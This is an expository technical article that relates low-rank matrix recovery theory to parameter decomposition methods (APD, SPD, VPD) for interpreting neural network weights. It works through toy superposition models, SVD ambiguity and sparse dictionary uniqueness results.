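# Low-rank matrix recovery and the decomposition of neural network weights

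## Weight matrices, rank and the recovery problem

Low-rank matrix recovery means reconstructing a matrix known to have a simple structure from incomplete, indirect or contaminated information. Researchers in signal processing and statistics have worked on it since the 2000s and have proved conditions under which the reconstruction is exact. Parameter decomposition is a newer line of research in which researchers try to write a neural network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as a sum of simple parts that each do one job. Both fields build matrices from the same elementary pieces, which raises the question of how much of the older theory applies to parameter decomposition.

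### What a weight matrix does

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Between layers, the information is a list of numbers called the activation vector. Each layer multiplies this vector by one or more weight matrices and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studied a small language model whose main activation vector has 768 entries. In each of the model's four layers, one weight matrix expands that vector to 3,072 entries and another shrinks it back. Each of these matrices holds about 2.4 million numbers, and looking at them one by one explains very little.

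The outer product of two vectors, UVᵀ, is a more useful unit than a single matrix entry. Applied to an activation vector x, it gives U multiplied by the number V·x, which measures how strongly x points along V. Researchers call V the read vector and U the write vector because the output depends on x only through V·x and is always a multiple of U. Every matrix is a sum of such outer products, and they are natural building blocks because none of them can be split into pieces that read or write fewer directions. A single entry is the special case that reads one coordinate and writes one coordinate, but the parts of trained networks that do recognisable jobs often do not line up with single coordinates. In parameter decomposition, a piece UVᵀ of one weight matrix is called a subcomponent. Some jobs need several subcomponents. For example, rotating a vector within a plane takes two.

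People want to split weights in this way because they want to reverse engineer networks, and the most popular tool for that, the sparse autoencoder, works on activations. It is a second network, trained to reconstruct each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. This shows what information is present at a layer but not how the weights produced it. Lee Sharkey, who helped develop the first parameter decomposition method, told Daniel Filan in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP that parameter decomposition focuses more on the computations than on their results. Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that methods which imitate a layer with simpler functions are hard to relate back to the parameters, so they give little help to someone who wants to edit a model precisely or predict its behaviour on unfamiliar data. Larger dictionaries also tend to divide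 features into finer ones, a problem known as feature splitting. Parameter decomposition should be less prone to this because its parts must add up to a fixed set of weights.

### Rank and the singular value decomposition

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that sum to it. A matrix usually has infinitely many such sums, and the singular value decomposition (SVD) picks out one in which the read vectors are perpendicular to each other and so are the write vectors. All these vectors have length one, and a non-negative number, the singular value, scales each piece. Here is a matrix of rank two with its SVD multiplied out:

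```
[3  0]     [1.5  1.5]     [ 1.5  -1.5]
[4  5]  =  [4.5  4.5]  +  [-0.5   0.5]
```

The first piece reads the direction (1, 1), writes the direction (1, 3) and has singular value √45, about 6.7. The second reads (1, −1), writes (3, −1) and has singular value √5, about 2.2.

The Frobenius norm of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is a common measure of its size, and the norm of the difference between two matrices is a common measure of how far apart they are. For the matrix above, the norm is √(9 + 16 + 25) = √50. The squared singular values of any matrix add up to its squared Frobenius norm. Here they are 45 and 5, which add up to 50.

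The Eckart–Young theorem connects the two ideas. It states that keeping the R largest singular values of a matrix, with their singular vectors, and dropping the rest gives the closest matrix of rank R in the Frobenius norm (Davenport and Romberg, 2016, *An overview of low-rank matrix recovery from incomplete observations*). In the example, the closest rank-one matrix is the first piece, at a distance of √5. The result is remarkable because the set of matrices of a given rank is not convex, and optimizing over nonconvex sets is usually hard.

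It is also an answer to a question about approximation, and someone looking for mechanisms has a different question. The same matrix splits just as exactly into its columns:

```
[3  0]     [3  0]     [0  0]
[4  5]  =  [4  0]  +  [0  5]
```

Suppose the network only receives inputs with one nonzero coordinate. Then each input uses only one of the column pieces, and removing the other would not change the output. Both SVD pieces, however, are used for every input. Truncating the SVD is worse still, because the closest rank-one matrix sends (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the same vector, (1.5, 4.5), and so loses the difference between the two inputs. Which split should be called "mechanisms" depends on the inputs, which the SVD does not take into account.

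### Five features in two dimensions

With two columns in two dimensions there are at least as many dimensions as parts. Trained networks appear not to respect that limit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this with a network small enough to draw. Its input x has five entries, each standing for a feature, some property that an input may or may not have. Each entry is zero with a fixed probability (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A weight matrix W with two rows and five columns squeezes x into the plane, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again, so that the output is

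ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where b is a learned vector of offsets, the bias. Training adjusts W and b to make the output match the input, with errors on more important features counting for more. Column i of W is the direction in the plane that stands for feature i.

When the features are dense, the model gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three, which is also the best a network without the ReLU can do. At 80% sparsity it keeps four features, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it keeps all five, and the columns form a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for a network representing more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

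A regular pentagon with columns of length one shows how this can work. If the first feature is 1 and the others are 0, the five outputs before the bias and the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, the dot products of the first column with all five. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero. A bias of about −0.31 removes the two small positive values as well, but it also lowers the correct output to 0.69. Lengthening the columns can make up some of that loss. If two features that are not neighbours on the pentagon are both 1, each comes out at 0.19 before the bias, while the absent feature between them comes out at 0.62. The arrangement fails badly on such inputs and is worthwhile only because they are rare. At 90% sparsity, about four in five of the inputs with any active features have exactly one.

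Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this generalises to real networks. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) at least studies the same model at a larger size, with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 are active on average. In narrow models, some features had columns of appreciable length and others had columns of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. Above a critical width, every feature had a column of appreciable length. That width grows roughly as k log(n/k), for n features of which k are active. The same expression appears in compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing a sparse vector from few measurements. In both regimes the models represented more features than they had dimensions. Decomposing the weights of a narrow model can therefore miss features, because a feature whose column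 has shrunk to zero can't be recovered from W.

In the pentagon model, the parts to recover are the five columns of W. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write each as a matrix that equals W in column c and is zero everywhere else. The five matrices sum to W exactly. Each has rank one, reading feature c from the input and writing its direction in the plane. If only feature c is active, replacing W with its matrix throughout the model gives nearly the same output, because the ReLU would have removed the missing terms anyway. The SVD cannot find these five parts because W has rank two, so the SVD gives only two nonzero components. For a regular pentagon, those two components are not unique, because the singular values are equal and any perpendicular pair of directions in the plane works equally well.

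Braun and colleagues call the five matrices reasonable candidates for the ground truth, and their caution is justified. Sharkey told Filan that it was still an open question whether a network has a true decomposition or whether the best one is just the shortest and simplest description anybody can find. This question arises for language models but hardly for toy models, whose designers chose the features. Recovery theory can't help answer it, because its theorems assume that a true answer exists.

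### The recovery problem

In a recovery problem, a procedure uses limited or mixed observations to reconstruct an unknown object with a known kind of structure. *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (Chandrasekaran, Recht and colleagues, 2010) describes the object as a sum of a few "atoms" from a known collection. For low-rank matrices, the atoms are the rank-one matrices. The observations are typically fixed weighted sums of the matrix's entries, perhaps with noise. Seeing only some of the entries is one example.

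Low-rank structure makes recovery easier by reducing the number of unknowns. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries, but one of rank 10 has only 19,900 degrees of freedom, so a few tens of thousands of observations might be enough to recover it.

An observation can also be a sum whose terms we want to recover. McCoy and Tropp (2012), in *Sharp recovery bounds for convex demixing, with applications*, give the example of an astronomical image that contains both pointlike stars and wispy galaxies. The two can be separated because they look different and neither fills the image. Summands with the same structure cannot be separated. For example, given the sum of two vectors that each have few nonzero entries in the same coordinates, there is no principled way to decide which vector each entry came from.

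Weight decomposition is a mixed problem, and at first sight a hopeless one. The analyst has all of W, without gaps or noise, but the summands are all of the same kind, so W alone is not enough to separate them. The analyst must also use how the network behaves on data when some of the parts are removed. Weight decomposition also differs from the problems in recovery theory, which assumes few atoms in total, fewer than the matrix has rows or columns. The pentagon has five parts in a matrix of rank two, and only the number of parts in use on any one input is small.

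A recovery guarantee is a theorem that some procedure returns the true answer. It combines answers to three questions, one of which is whether only one low-rank matrix fits the observations. In *Unicity conditions for low-rank matrix recovery*, Eldar, Needell and Plan (2011) asked how many random observations determine a low-rank matrix if any method may be used, however slow. Their theorem shows that 19,901 observations, one more than the degrees of freedom, are enough for a particular 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 10. For a single set of observations to work for all such matrices, 39,600 are enough.

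Knowing that the solution is unique does not provide a way to compute it. Finding the lowest-rank matrix that fits the observations is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects an efficient method to exist. We therefore also need to know whether the true matrix minimizes some tractable objective. The usual candidate is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. By the bound of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 59,700 random observations are enough for it in the same example, about three times as many as uniqueness requires.

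Standard methods reach the minimum of a convex objective like the nuclear norm. For large matrices, though, practitioners often store and optimise the two factors of the matrix instead of the matrix itself, which makes the problem non-convex. Davenport and Romberg report that one popular method of this type, which improves the factors in turn, has few general guarantees and tends to depend heavily on its starting point.

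Parameter decomposition also optimises factors by gradient descent, and a wrong result could come from any of the three sources. Some of these sources can be told apart on the pentagon. Braun and colleagues recovered the directions of the columns almost exactly, but the lengths came out about a tenth too short. They suspect that two terms of the training objective conflict, which would put its minimum slightly away from the true answer. They also found training in two dimensions very brittle, which looks more like a fault of the optimisation. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, changed the method and brought the lengths to within one per cent of the correct values. They could measure this because they knew the correct columns, which nobody knows for a language model.

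## How current methods split network weights

Two methods have recovered the pentagon's columns: Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD, January 2025) and Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD, June 2025). In 2026 largely the same researchers extended SPD into adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) and used it on a small language model. All three methods train the parts so that the network needs few of them on any one input. They differ mainly in how they test whether the network needs a part.

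### The description-length objective

Braun and colleagues derived the objective for APD from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of some data is the shortest one. Here the description must specify which parts of the network matter for its output on a given input, and how much. Suppose the network consists of C rank-one parts and recording how much one part matters takes α bits. A list covering every part takes Cα bits. If most parts do not matter on this input, listing only those that do is shorter. Each entry then needs α bits for the value and log₂(C) bits to identify the part. With 1,024 parts, five of which matter, and α equal to 8, the full list takes 8,192 bits and the short one takes 5 × (8 + 10) = 90.

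Some parts always act together, like the two subcomponents of a rotation. Listing them separately takes 2 × (10 + 8) = 36 bits. If the catalogue has a single entry for the pair, one index is enough and the cost falls to 10 + 2 × 8 = 26. An active component therefore costs log₂(C) plus α times its rank, and the description length for an input x is

L(x) = Σ (log₂(C) + α · rank(P_c)),

summed over the components P_c that are active on x. A component can extend over several weight matrices, in which case its rank is the sum of its ranks in each of them.

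In this derivation α measures precision, but in practice it controls how finely the objective divides the network. If α is zero, merging components never makes the objective worse, so the optimum is one component containing the whole network. If α is very large, all components are rank-one. The derivation does not fix a value in between, so two analysts can apply the same principle to the same network and get different components.

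### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

Neither the rank of a component nor the number of active components changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent cannot minimise L(x) directly. APD works with substitutes. It starts with C components, each of which has a value for every weight in the network, and repeats these steps:

1. Run the original network on an input and compute the gradient of each output with respect to the weights. The dot product of this gradient with a component estimates how much that output would change without the component. The root mean square of the estimates over all outputs is the component's attribution.
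2. Add up only the k components with the largest attributions, and run the network a second time with this sum in place of its weights.
3. Adjust the components by gradient descent to reduce a weighted sum of three losses.

The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of all the components. The minimality loss is the difference between the outputs of the two runs. The simplicity loss is a Schatten-p penalty on the active components, used as a proxy for rank, and it probably caused the shortened columns in the pentagon. No loss penalizes the number of active components, because k fixes their average number over a batch of inputs in advance. Some inputs can therefore have more active components than others.

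These losses do not guarantee that the components reflect how the network works. In a counterexample from Braun and colleagues, C − 1 components are separate networks, each an expert at one of the original's tasks, and the last component is the original weights minus the sum of the experts. The components add up exactly to the original and one of them is enough for any task, but someone could have trained the experts without looking inside the original. Braun and colleagues therefore define inactive components more strictly, as ones that can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. The experts fail this test because removing only the last component leaves the sum of unrelated networks. The parameter linearity assumption is that a real network's mechanisms would pass. There are too many combinations to check, so APD uses the attributions as an approximation.

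Braun and colleagues afterwards checked some combinations of components on a toy network that computes x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs. Each input is nonzero about 1% of the time, and the network has only 50 neurons, so the functions have to share them. APD found a component for each function. Removing half of the components usually changed the output little if those for the active inputs were kept, but the error was much larger when those were removed too. However, some components also computed part of a second function.

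The choice of k explains some of these faults. On average one function is active, but the number varies, so the researchers set k to 1.28 to ensure that active functions would almost never outnumber active components. With this surplus, APD spread some functions over several components, but when k was 1, more components computed two functions. Researchers can estimate k from the data in a toy network, but nobody knows what it should be for a language model.

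When the researchers divided the 50 neurons between two layers, APD also found components that spanned both, though with more errors. A hand-written network for four trigonometric functions was even harder to decompose. The researchers show a roughly correct decomposition that they picked from many runs.

### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

APD needs a lot of memory because each component is as large as the network. Its gradients can also be misleading. For example, an attention head, which moves information between positions in a language model's text, can focus so completely on one position that small changes in the weights have almost no effect, even though removing a whole component would have a large one. For SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues changed both the components and the test of whether a component matters.

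Each part is a rank-one subcomponent of a single weight matrix. For a 768 × 768 matrix, an APD component has 589,824 entries, while a subcomponent's read and write vectors have 1,536 in total. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, which the pentagon example requires.

Instead of estimating the effect of removing a part, SPD removes parts by random amounts and compares the outputs. For each subcomponent, a very small neural network receives V·x, the strength with which the subcomponent reads the input, and predicts its causal importance g, a number from 0 to 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by an ablation mask

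m = g + (1 − g) · r,

where r is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The mask can thus fall anywhere between g and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays intact, one with importance 0.95 loses at most 5%, and one with importance 0 may lose anything from nothing to all of itself. The masked subcomponents add up to a new set of weights, and the network runs again with these.

SPD minimises a weighted sum of four losses. The first is the faithfulness loss from APD. The second, the stochastic reconstruction loss, is the difference between the outputs of the original and the masked network, and the third is an auxiliary version that masks only one matrix at a time. The fourth is a penalty on the importances, the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents. Without this penalty, setting every g to 1 would be a perfect solution. The penalty pushes g down wherever removing the subcomponent has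 little effect on the output.

The pentagon shows why this favours the columns. Suppose that only the first feature is present, with value 1, and that SPD has found the five column matrices. If the first matrix has importance 1 and the others 0, and the same masks are applied in both places where the model uses W, the five outputs before the bias are 1, 0.31m₂, −0.81m₃, −0.81m₄ and 0.31m₅. A bias of −0.31 and the ReLU turn the last four into zero whatever the masks are, so the output stays the same with a total importance of 1. The two pieces of the SVD also add up to W, but most inputs need both, for a total of 2.

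SPD had 20 subcomponents available for the pentagon and left the 15 unneeded ones close to zero. It did about as well on a larger model with 40 features in ten dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues then tested for feature splitting by inserting an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, into the middle of the pentagon model. SPD found two subcomponents for the identity matrix, matching its rank, and five for W, while APD failed on this model.

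On the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, APD and SPD gave different results. Both split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one for each function. APD did the same with the matrix leading out of them, but SPD found 50 subcomponents there that tended to be active together whatever the input, in effect a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure which result to expect. They prefer SPD's because it reproduces the original computations more cleanly, and they attribute APD's to a badly chosen k. Their preference is reasonable, but nobody had an independent standard for how this matrix should be split, even in a toy network. With a heavier importance penalty, SPD also produced about one part per function, with larger errors. While working on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues traced most of this spurious splitting to an implementation detail that had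 allowed slightly negative masks.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to transformers, the kind of network used for language models. In a transformer, a word's importance can depend on the words around it. If "bank" appears once meaning the side of a river and once meaning a financial institution, a predictor that receives only V·x may have to give both the same importance. Christensen and Smith therefore also gave the predictors information from other positions.

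They began with a two-layer transformer trained on random sequences of tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes. One special token appears twice, once at a random position and again at the end, and the network must output the token that followed its first appearance. The first layer has to mark that token as the successor of the special one, and the second layer has to find the mark and copy the token. Researchers call this circuit an induction head. SPD found one subcomponent in each of five attention matrices and 11 in the sixth, which carries the identity of the token to copy. The decomposed network's outputs were almost identical to the original's, but the attention pattern in its first layer differed noticeably, so a decomposition can evidently match the outputs without matching every intermediate step.

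Christensen and Smith then decomposed parts of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, using two sentences, one stating that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing one or two directions in the first layer made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one athlete and had little effect on the other. The model still named Tiger Woods as the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had removed only the link from athlete to sport. With so little data, however, training can write new computation into subcomponents that the two sentences do not need. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by masking only a random selection of layers at a time.

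### Adversarial parameter decomposition

For language models, random masks proved too weak a test. Bushnaq and colleagues report that after training with random masks alone, they could find masks under which the model did worse than random guessing. To see how this can happen, suppose 1,000 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each shift some output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Under random masks the shifts nearly cancel, and the typical error is about 0.1. An adversarial mask that removes only those pushing the output down produces an error of 5.

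VPD therefore adds an adversarial loss. A second optimiser adjusts the numbers r three times per training step to make the output as wrong as possible. The values carry over from one batch of text to the next, which favours masks that do harm on many inputs. Superposition leaves a little interference from unused mechanisms on every input. If the adversary could fit its masks to each input separately, it could add up this interference, as in the calculation above, and make an essentially correct decomposition appear wrong. The random masks remain as a second reconstruction loss. The protection is partial, since a longer search still finds harmful masks.

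VPD also adds a new frequency penalty, because a single rank-one matrix can combine two unrelated mechanisms. If the mechanisms write in the same direction, as UV_Aᵀ and UV_Bᵀ do, their sum is the rank-one matrix U(V_A + V_B)ᵀ. When the network never needs both at once, splitting them doesn't lower the importance penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues found subcomponents that seemed to be merged in this way, with one use when V·x was strongly positive and an unrelated one when it was strongly negative. The frequency penalty favors splitting them. For each subcomponent, VPD adds up gᵖ over all positions in a batch of text. The penalty is proportional to s · log₂(1 + s), where s is that sum. For one subcomponent with importance 1 at eight positions, this expression equals 8 × log₂(9), or about 25. For two subcomponents with importance 1 at four positions each, the total is 2 × 4 × log₂(5), or about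 19. The researchers justify the logarithm by arguing that a frequently used subcomponent has to be described more precisely, though they arrived at it largely by trial and error.

In SPD, the subcomponents add up to the weights only approximately. VPD makes the sum exact by giving each matrix W a delta component,

Δ = W − Σ UVᵀ.

The delta component can have any rank, so it could contain a lot of unexplained computation. To prevent this, VPD sets the component's causal importance to zero on every input, so the output should stay the same whether the component is present, partly removed or absent. A fifth loss keeps its entries small.

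A clustering step can then group the subcomponents into components, using the description length from APD again. Each subcomponent starts as its own group. The algorithm repeatedly merges two groups, choosing at random with a strong preference for the cheapest mergers, until only one group is left. It then goes back to the point where merging began to raise the cost. For two subcomponents that are active equally often, merging pays if

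α < (q / (1 − q)) · (log₂(K) / 2),

where K is the number of groups and q is the probability that one is active when the other is. With 10,000 groups and α equal to 20, q has to be above about 75%. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and seldom used the clusters, because they found most subcomponents interpretable on their own. The algorithm also compares activity only at the same position in the text, so it can miss a mechanism like an induction head, whose parts operate at different positions. The evidence from the language model is therefore mostly about subcomponents, and says much less about whole mechanisms.

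### Results on a language model

The model is the four-layer transformer introduced earlier, which has 67 million parameters and was trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. Bushnaq and colleagues left out the matrices that translate between tokens and activation vectors and decomposed the other 24, which hold about 28 million parameters. Each layer has four attention matrices and two in its MLP, the block that expands the activation vector and shrinks it back. One separate transformer predicts the importance of every subcomponent from the model's activations. Judging by its layer sizes, this predictor has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model.

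VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available. At the end of training, 9,972 were alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. At a typical position in the text, about 205 had an importance above zero, or 2.1% of those alive. The number alive varied by layer, from 848 in the second to 3,709 in the first.

Each matrix has about 415 live subcomponents on average and can have a rank of up to 768. The second layer's query matrix, which helps determine where attention goes, has only 15 live subcomponents. Unless that matrix has a very low rank, the rest of it must be in dead subcomponents and the delta component. The exact sum therefore includes a lot that VPD treats as unnecessary on almost every input.

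To test how much of the model's ability the subcomponents capture, Bushnaq and colleagues ran it without the delta components and measured its validation loss. This is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token in text it was not trained on. For each result, they also found what share of its training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

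| Version of the model | Validation loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, unmasked | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9% |

Keeping only the subcomponents with importance above zero lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth. This is worse than using random masks, so the supposedly unimportant subcomponents together still help somewhat. The 205 active subcomponents are a rough summary of what the model does at each position. Bushnaq and colleagues say they could easily have made this version almost perfect by including it in the training loss. They chose not to because a decomposition can pass that test trivially, for example by having a separate component for every input that just reproduces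 the right output.

Many of the subcomponents have a recognisable use. One in the second layer responds to the word "it", and another to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens. Two more, in that layer's query and key matrices, together direct several attention heads to recent tokens. These two are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, so not every subcomponent has to be used sparsely.

Bushnaq and colleagues also changed the write vector of one subcomponent that responds to the beginnings of emoticons, so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects. They had chosen this task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons.

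The main alternatives to VPD for this kind of analysis are transcoders. A transcoder replaces an MLP with a wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. In the cross-layer version, a unit can write to several layers. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the validation loss rose. It rose less with VPD than with either kind of transcoder at the same sparsity, whether they counted active units per module, active units per MLP or active parameters. However, they had trained VPD to match the model's final output and the transcoders, as is usual, to match the activations at each layer, and they concede that this was arguably unfair.

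VPD lost its advantage when the researchers also trained the transcoders on the final output. The best transcoders trained with the original model's activations at every layer did better than VPD when both were tested with those activations. With 16 active units per layer, they raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. But when each layer instead received the slightly wrong output of the replacements before it, transcoders trained on the original activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained to cope with such errors did badly when there were none. VPD raised the loss by between about 0.32 and 0.42 in all the conditions. Training on the final output also made the transcoders' units less coherent, in that a language model acting as judge found it harder to tell what the inputs that activated a unit had in common. By the same test, VPD's subcomponents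 were about as coherent as the units of transcoders trained layer by layer, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

VPD has a clearer advantage on feature splitting. If it replaced two subcomponents with many specialised ones in the same plane, random masks would switch on several of them at once and their combined output would be wrong. The researchers tested this by giving VPD half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. It always used between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the figure above), while the transcoders used almost all the units they had. In another test, 57% of the units in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. This result is weaker evidence, because VPD's write vectors vary considerably from run to run, so a subcomponent may fail to match even its true counterpart.

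### The task as a recovery problem

In the terms of recovery theory, the analyst knows the weight matrices and can observe the network's output on sample inputs under any change to them. The unknowns are the number of subcomponents, their read and write vectors, their causal importances on each input and their grouping into components. A solution should meet three conditions:

- **Exact sum.** In each matrix, W = Σ UVᵀ + Δ.
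- **Removability.** On each input x, the output stays nearly the same for all masks between g(x) and 1, and for any mask between 0 and 1 on the delta component.
- **Economy.** The total importance, averaged over inputs, is as small as possible. For components of higher rank, each unit of rank adds α to the cost.

The requirement that the components sum exactly to the original weights is linear, like the observations in matrix recovery. Removability is nonlinear because it constrains the output of the whole network, which is not a linear function of the masked weights. It also imposes infinitely many conditions on each input, and training checks only a small sample of them. The delta component guarantees the exact sum. VPD turns the other conditions into losses and trades them off against each other, so the resulting decomposition depends on how the losses are weighted.

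Without the economy condition, the problem has too many solutions. If every importance is 1, every mask on a subcomponent is also 1, and any set of rank-one matrices with the right sum meets the other two conditions. The SVD of each weight matrix gives one such set. The choice among these sets therefore depends on how few subcomponents the network needs on each input.

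## When the parts of a matrix are uniquely determined

The SVD of a weight matrix is one of infinitely many ways to write it as a sum of rank-one parts. To see how large the choice is, collect the write vectors of the parts as the columns of a matrix U and the read vectors as the columns of V, so that W = UVᵀ. For any invertible matrix Q,

(UQ)(VQ⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = UQQ⁻¹Vᵀ = UVᵀ = W,

where Q⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of Q. The columns of UQ and VQ⁻ᵀ are therefore another set of write and read vectors with the same sum. If Q only reorders or rescales the columns, the outer products stay the same and no harm is done. For a sum with as few parts as possible, every other Q gives different parts.

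The 2 × 2 identity matrix is the simplest example:

```
[1  0]     [1  0]     [0  0]
[0  1]  =  [0  0]  +  [0  1]

[1  0]     [0.5  0.5]     [ 0.5  -0.5]
[0  1]  =  [0.5  0.5]  +  [-0.5   0.5]

[1  0]     [1  -1]     [0  1]
[0  1]  =  [0   0]  +  [0  1]
```

The parts in the first line read and write along the coordinate axes, and those in the second along the diagonals. The parts in the third line are not perpendicular. One reads (1, −1) and writes (1, 0), and the other reads (0, 1) and writes (1, 1).

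For any invertible matrix, an analyst can pick any linearly independent write vectors and solve for the read vectors. With a 768 × 768 matrix, this choice has 768 × 767 = 589,056 degrees of freedom, almost as many as the matrix has entries. Using more parts than the rank adds more solutions. Jin, Bing and Zhang (2021) start from the same ambiguity in *Unique sparse decomposition of low rank matrices* and point out that choosing one factorisation requires additional structure.

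### The SVD as an interpretation method

The SVD adds the requirement that the vectors be perpendicular. If the singular values are all different, only one decomposition meets this requirement, apart from sign changes. The identity matrix has two equal singular values, which is why the first two lines above are both valid SVDs.

Mechanisms have no obvious reason to be perpendicular. Suppose that one mechanism reads (1, 0) and writes to the first output, while another, equally strong, reads a direction 45 degrees away, (0.71, 0.71), and writes to the second output:

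```
[1     0   ]     [1  0]     [0     0   ]
[0.71  0.71]  =  [0  0]  +  [0.71  0.71]
```

The larger piece of the SVD, with singular value 1.31, reads the direction halfway between the two mechanisms' input directions and writes equally to both outputs. The smaller piece, with singular value 0.54, reads the perpendicular direction and writes to both outputs equally but with opposite signs. Each piece mixes the two mechanisms equally, even though there is no superposition, since there are only two mechanisms in two dimensions.

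Researchers nevertheless use the SVD to interpret weights because it requires neither data nor training. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) applied it to the attention heads in the last four layers of the image encoder of CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space. Each head's value-output matrix, which determines what information the head copies, has rank 64, so the SVD gives 64 pairs of singular vectors. Gentile and colleagues approximated each vector by a positive combination of a few text concepts, chosen to match the vector and to be related to each other. One head's first singular vector became a mixture of "pink red", "red telephone" and other reds, and another head's became a mixture of "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". Earlier work on language models had only looked up the tokens nearest to each singular vector,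 which Gentile and colleagues consider incomplete.

They strengthened or weakened individual singular vectors, which made CLIP less sensitive to misleading backgrounds and unsafe content and improved its classification accuracy without retraining. They also found that fine-tuning mostly changes the strengths of existing directions and adds few new ones. These results are good evidence that many singular vectors have a coherent meaning, but weaker evidence that the vectors are separate mechanisms, because a mixture of several detectors for shades of red would look just as coherent. A head of rank 64 also has only 64 nonzero singular values, however many concepts it handles.

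On the small induction-head network described earlier, Christensen and Smith compared SPD with a greedy procedure that truncates the SVD of each matrix. SPD matched the network's output distribution with a smaller decomposition. This could be because the useful parts are not perpendicular, but truncation is also at a disadvantage because it must keep the same directions for every input.

### Sparse factors

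Another way to remove the ambiguity is to require one of the two factors to be sparse. In dictionary learning, each column of a data matrix Y is a sample that combines a few columns of an unknown matrix A, the dictionary. This gives Y = AX, where most entries of X are zero. An invertible matrix Q still gives an alternative factorization, (AQ)(Q⁻¹X), but Q⁻¹X usually has many more nonzero entries than X. Sparse autoencoders address the same problem for activation vectors.

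Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, turned this observation into a theorem for dictionaries with as many elements as dimensions. Each row of X shows which samples use one dictionary element. If every element appears at random in 10% of the samples, a combination of two rows is nonzero in about 19% of them. The true rows are therefore the sparsest vectors that anyone can build by combining rows of Y. The theorem has three conditions:

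- The dictionary A is an invertible n × n matrix.
- Each entry of X is nonzero independently with probability θ, which lies between 1/n and some constant, and the nonzero values are random and symmetric around zero.
- There are more than C·n·log n samples, for some constant C.

With high probability, any other factorisation whose densest row is no denser than that of X is then the same up to order and scale. When the elements are rare, recovery needs nearly this many samples, because an element that never appears in the data cannot be recovered, and if θ is close to 1/n, it takes about n log n samples for all n elements to appear.

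A unique factorisation can still be hard to find. Spielman and colleagues also designed an algorithm based on linear programming, but their guarantee requires about n² log² n samples, each with at most about √n active elements. They proved that algorithms of this kind fail when samples have more than roughly √(n log n) active elements, although the factorisation may still be unique.

Superposition requires more dictionary elements than dimensions. For this case, Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that no two different combinations of up to k elements give the same sample. This is equivalent to any 2k columns of A being linearly independent. The pentagon from the toy model satisfies the condition for k = 1, because no two of its columns are parallel, but not for k = 2, because four vectors in a plane are never linearly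 independent. The theorem therefore guarantees that its columns can be recovered from inputs with one active feature, but does not cover inputs with two. The condition is much less restrictive in higher dimensions, because random dictionaries of m elements meet it when the number of dimensions is at least a constant times k log(m/k).

The weak point of Hillar and Sommer's theorem is that it requires k + 1 random samples for every possible set of k active elements. With 100 elements and five active at a time, that is 6 × 75,287,520, or about 452 million samples. For a square dictionary of the same size, n log n is about 460, multiplied by an unspecified constant. *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) gives an algorithm guaranteed to find the dictionary from far fewer samples, roughly r log r for r elements. But the nonzero coefficients must all be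 +1 or −1, and the number of active elements may grow no faster than the fifth root of the dimension and the sixth root of r. The fifth root of 768 is 3.8, while VPD keeps between eight and nine subcomponents active per matrix on average. The 2013 theorem doesn't specify its constants, so this comparison shows only that the sparsity requirement is strict.

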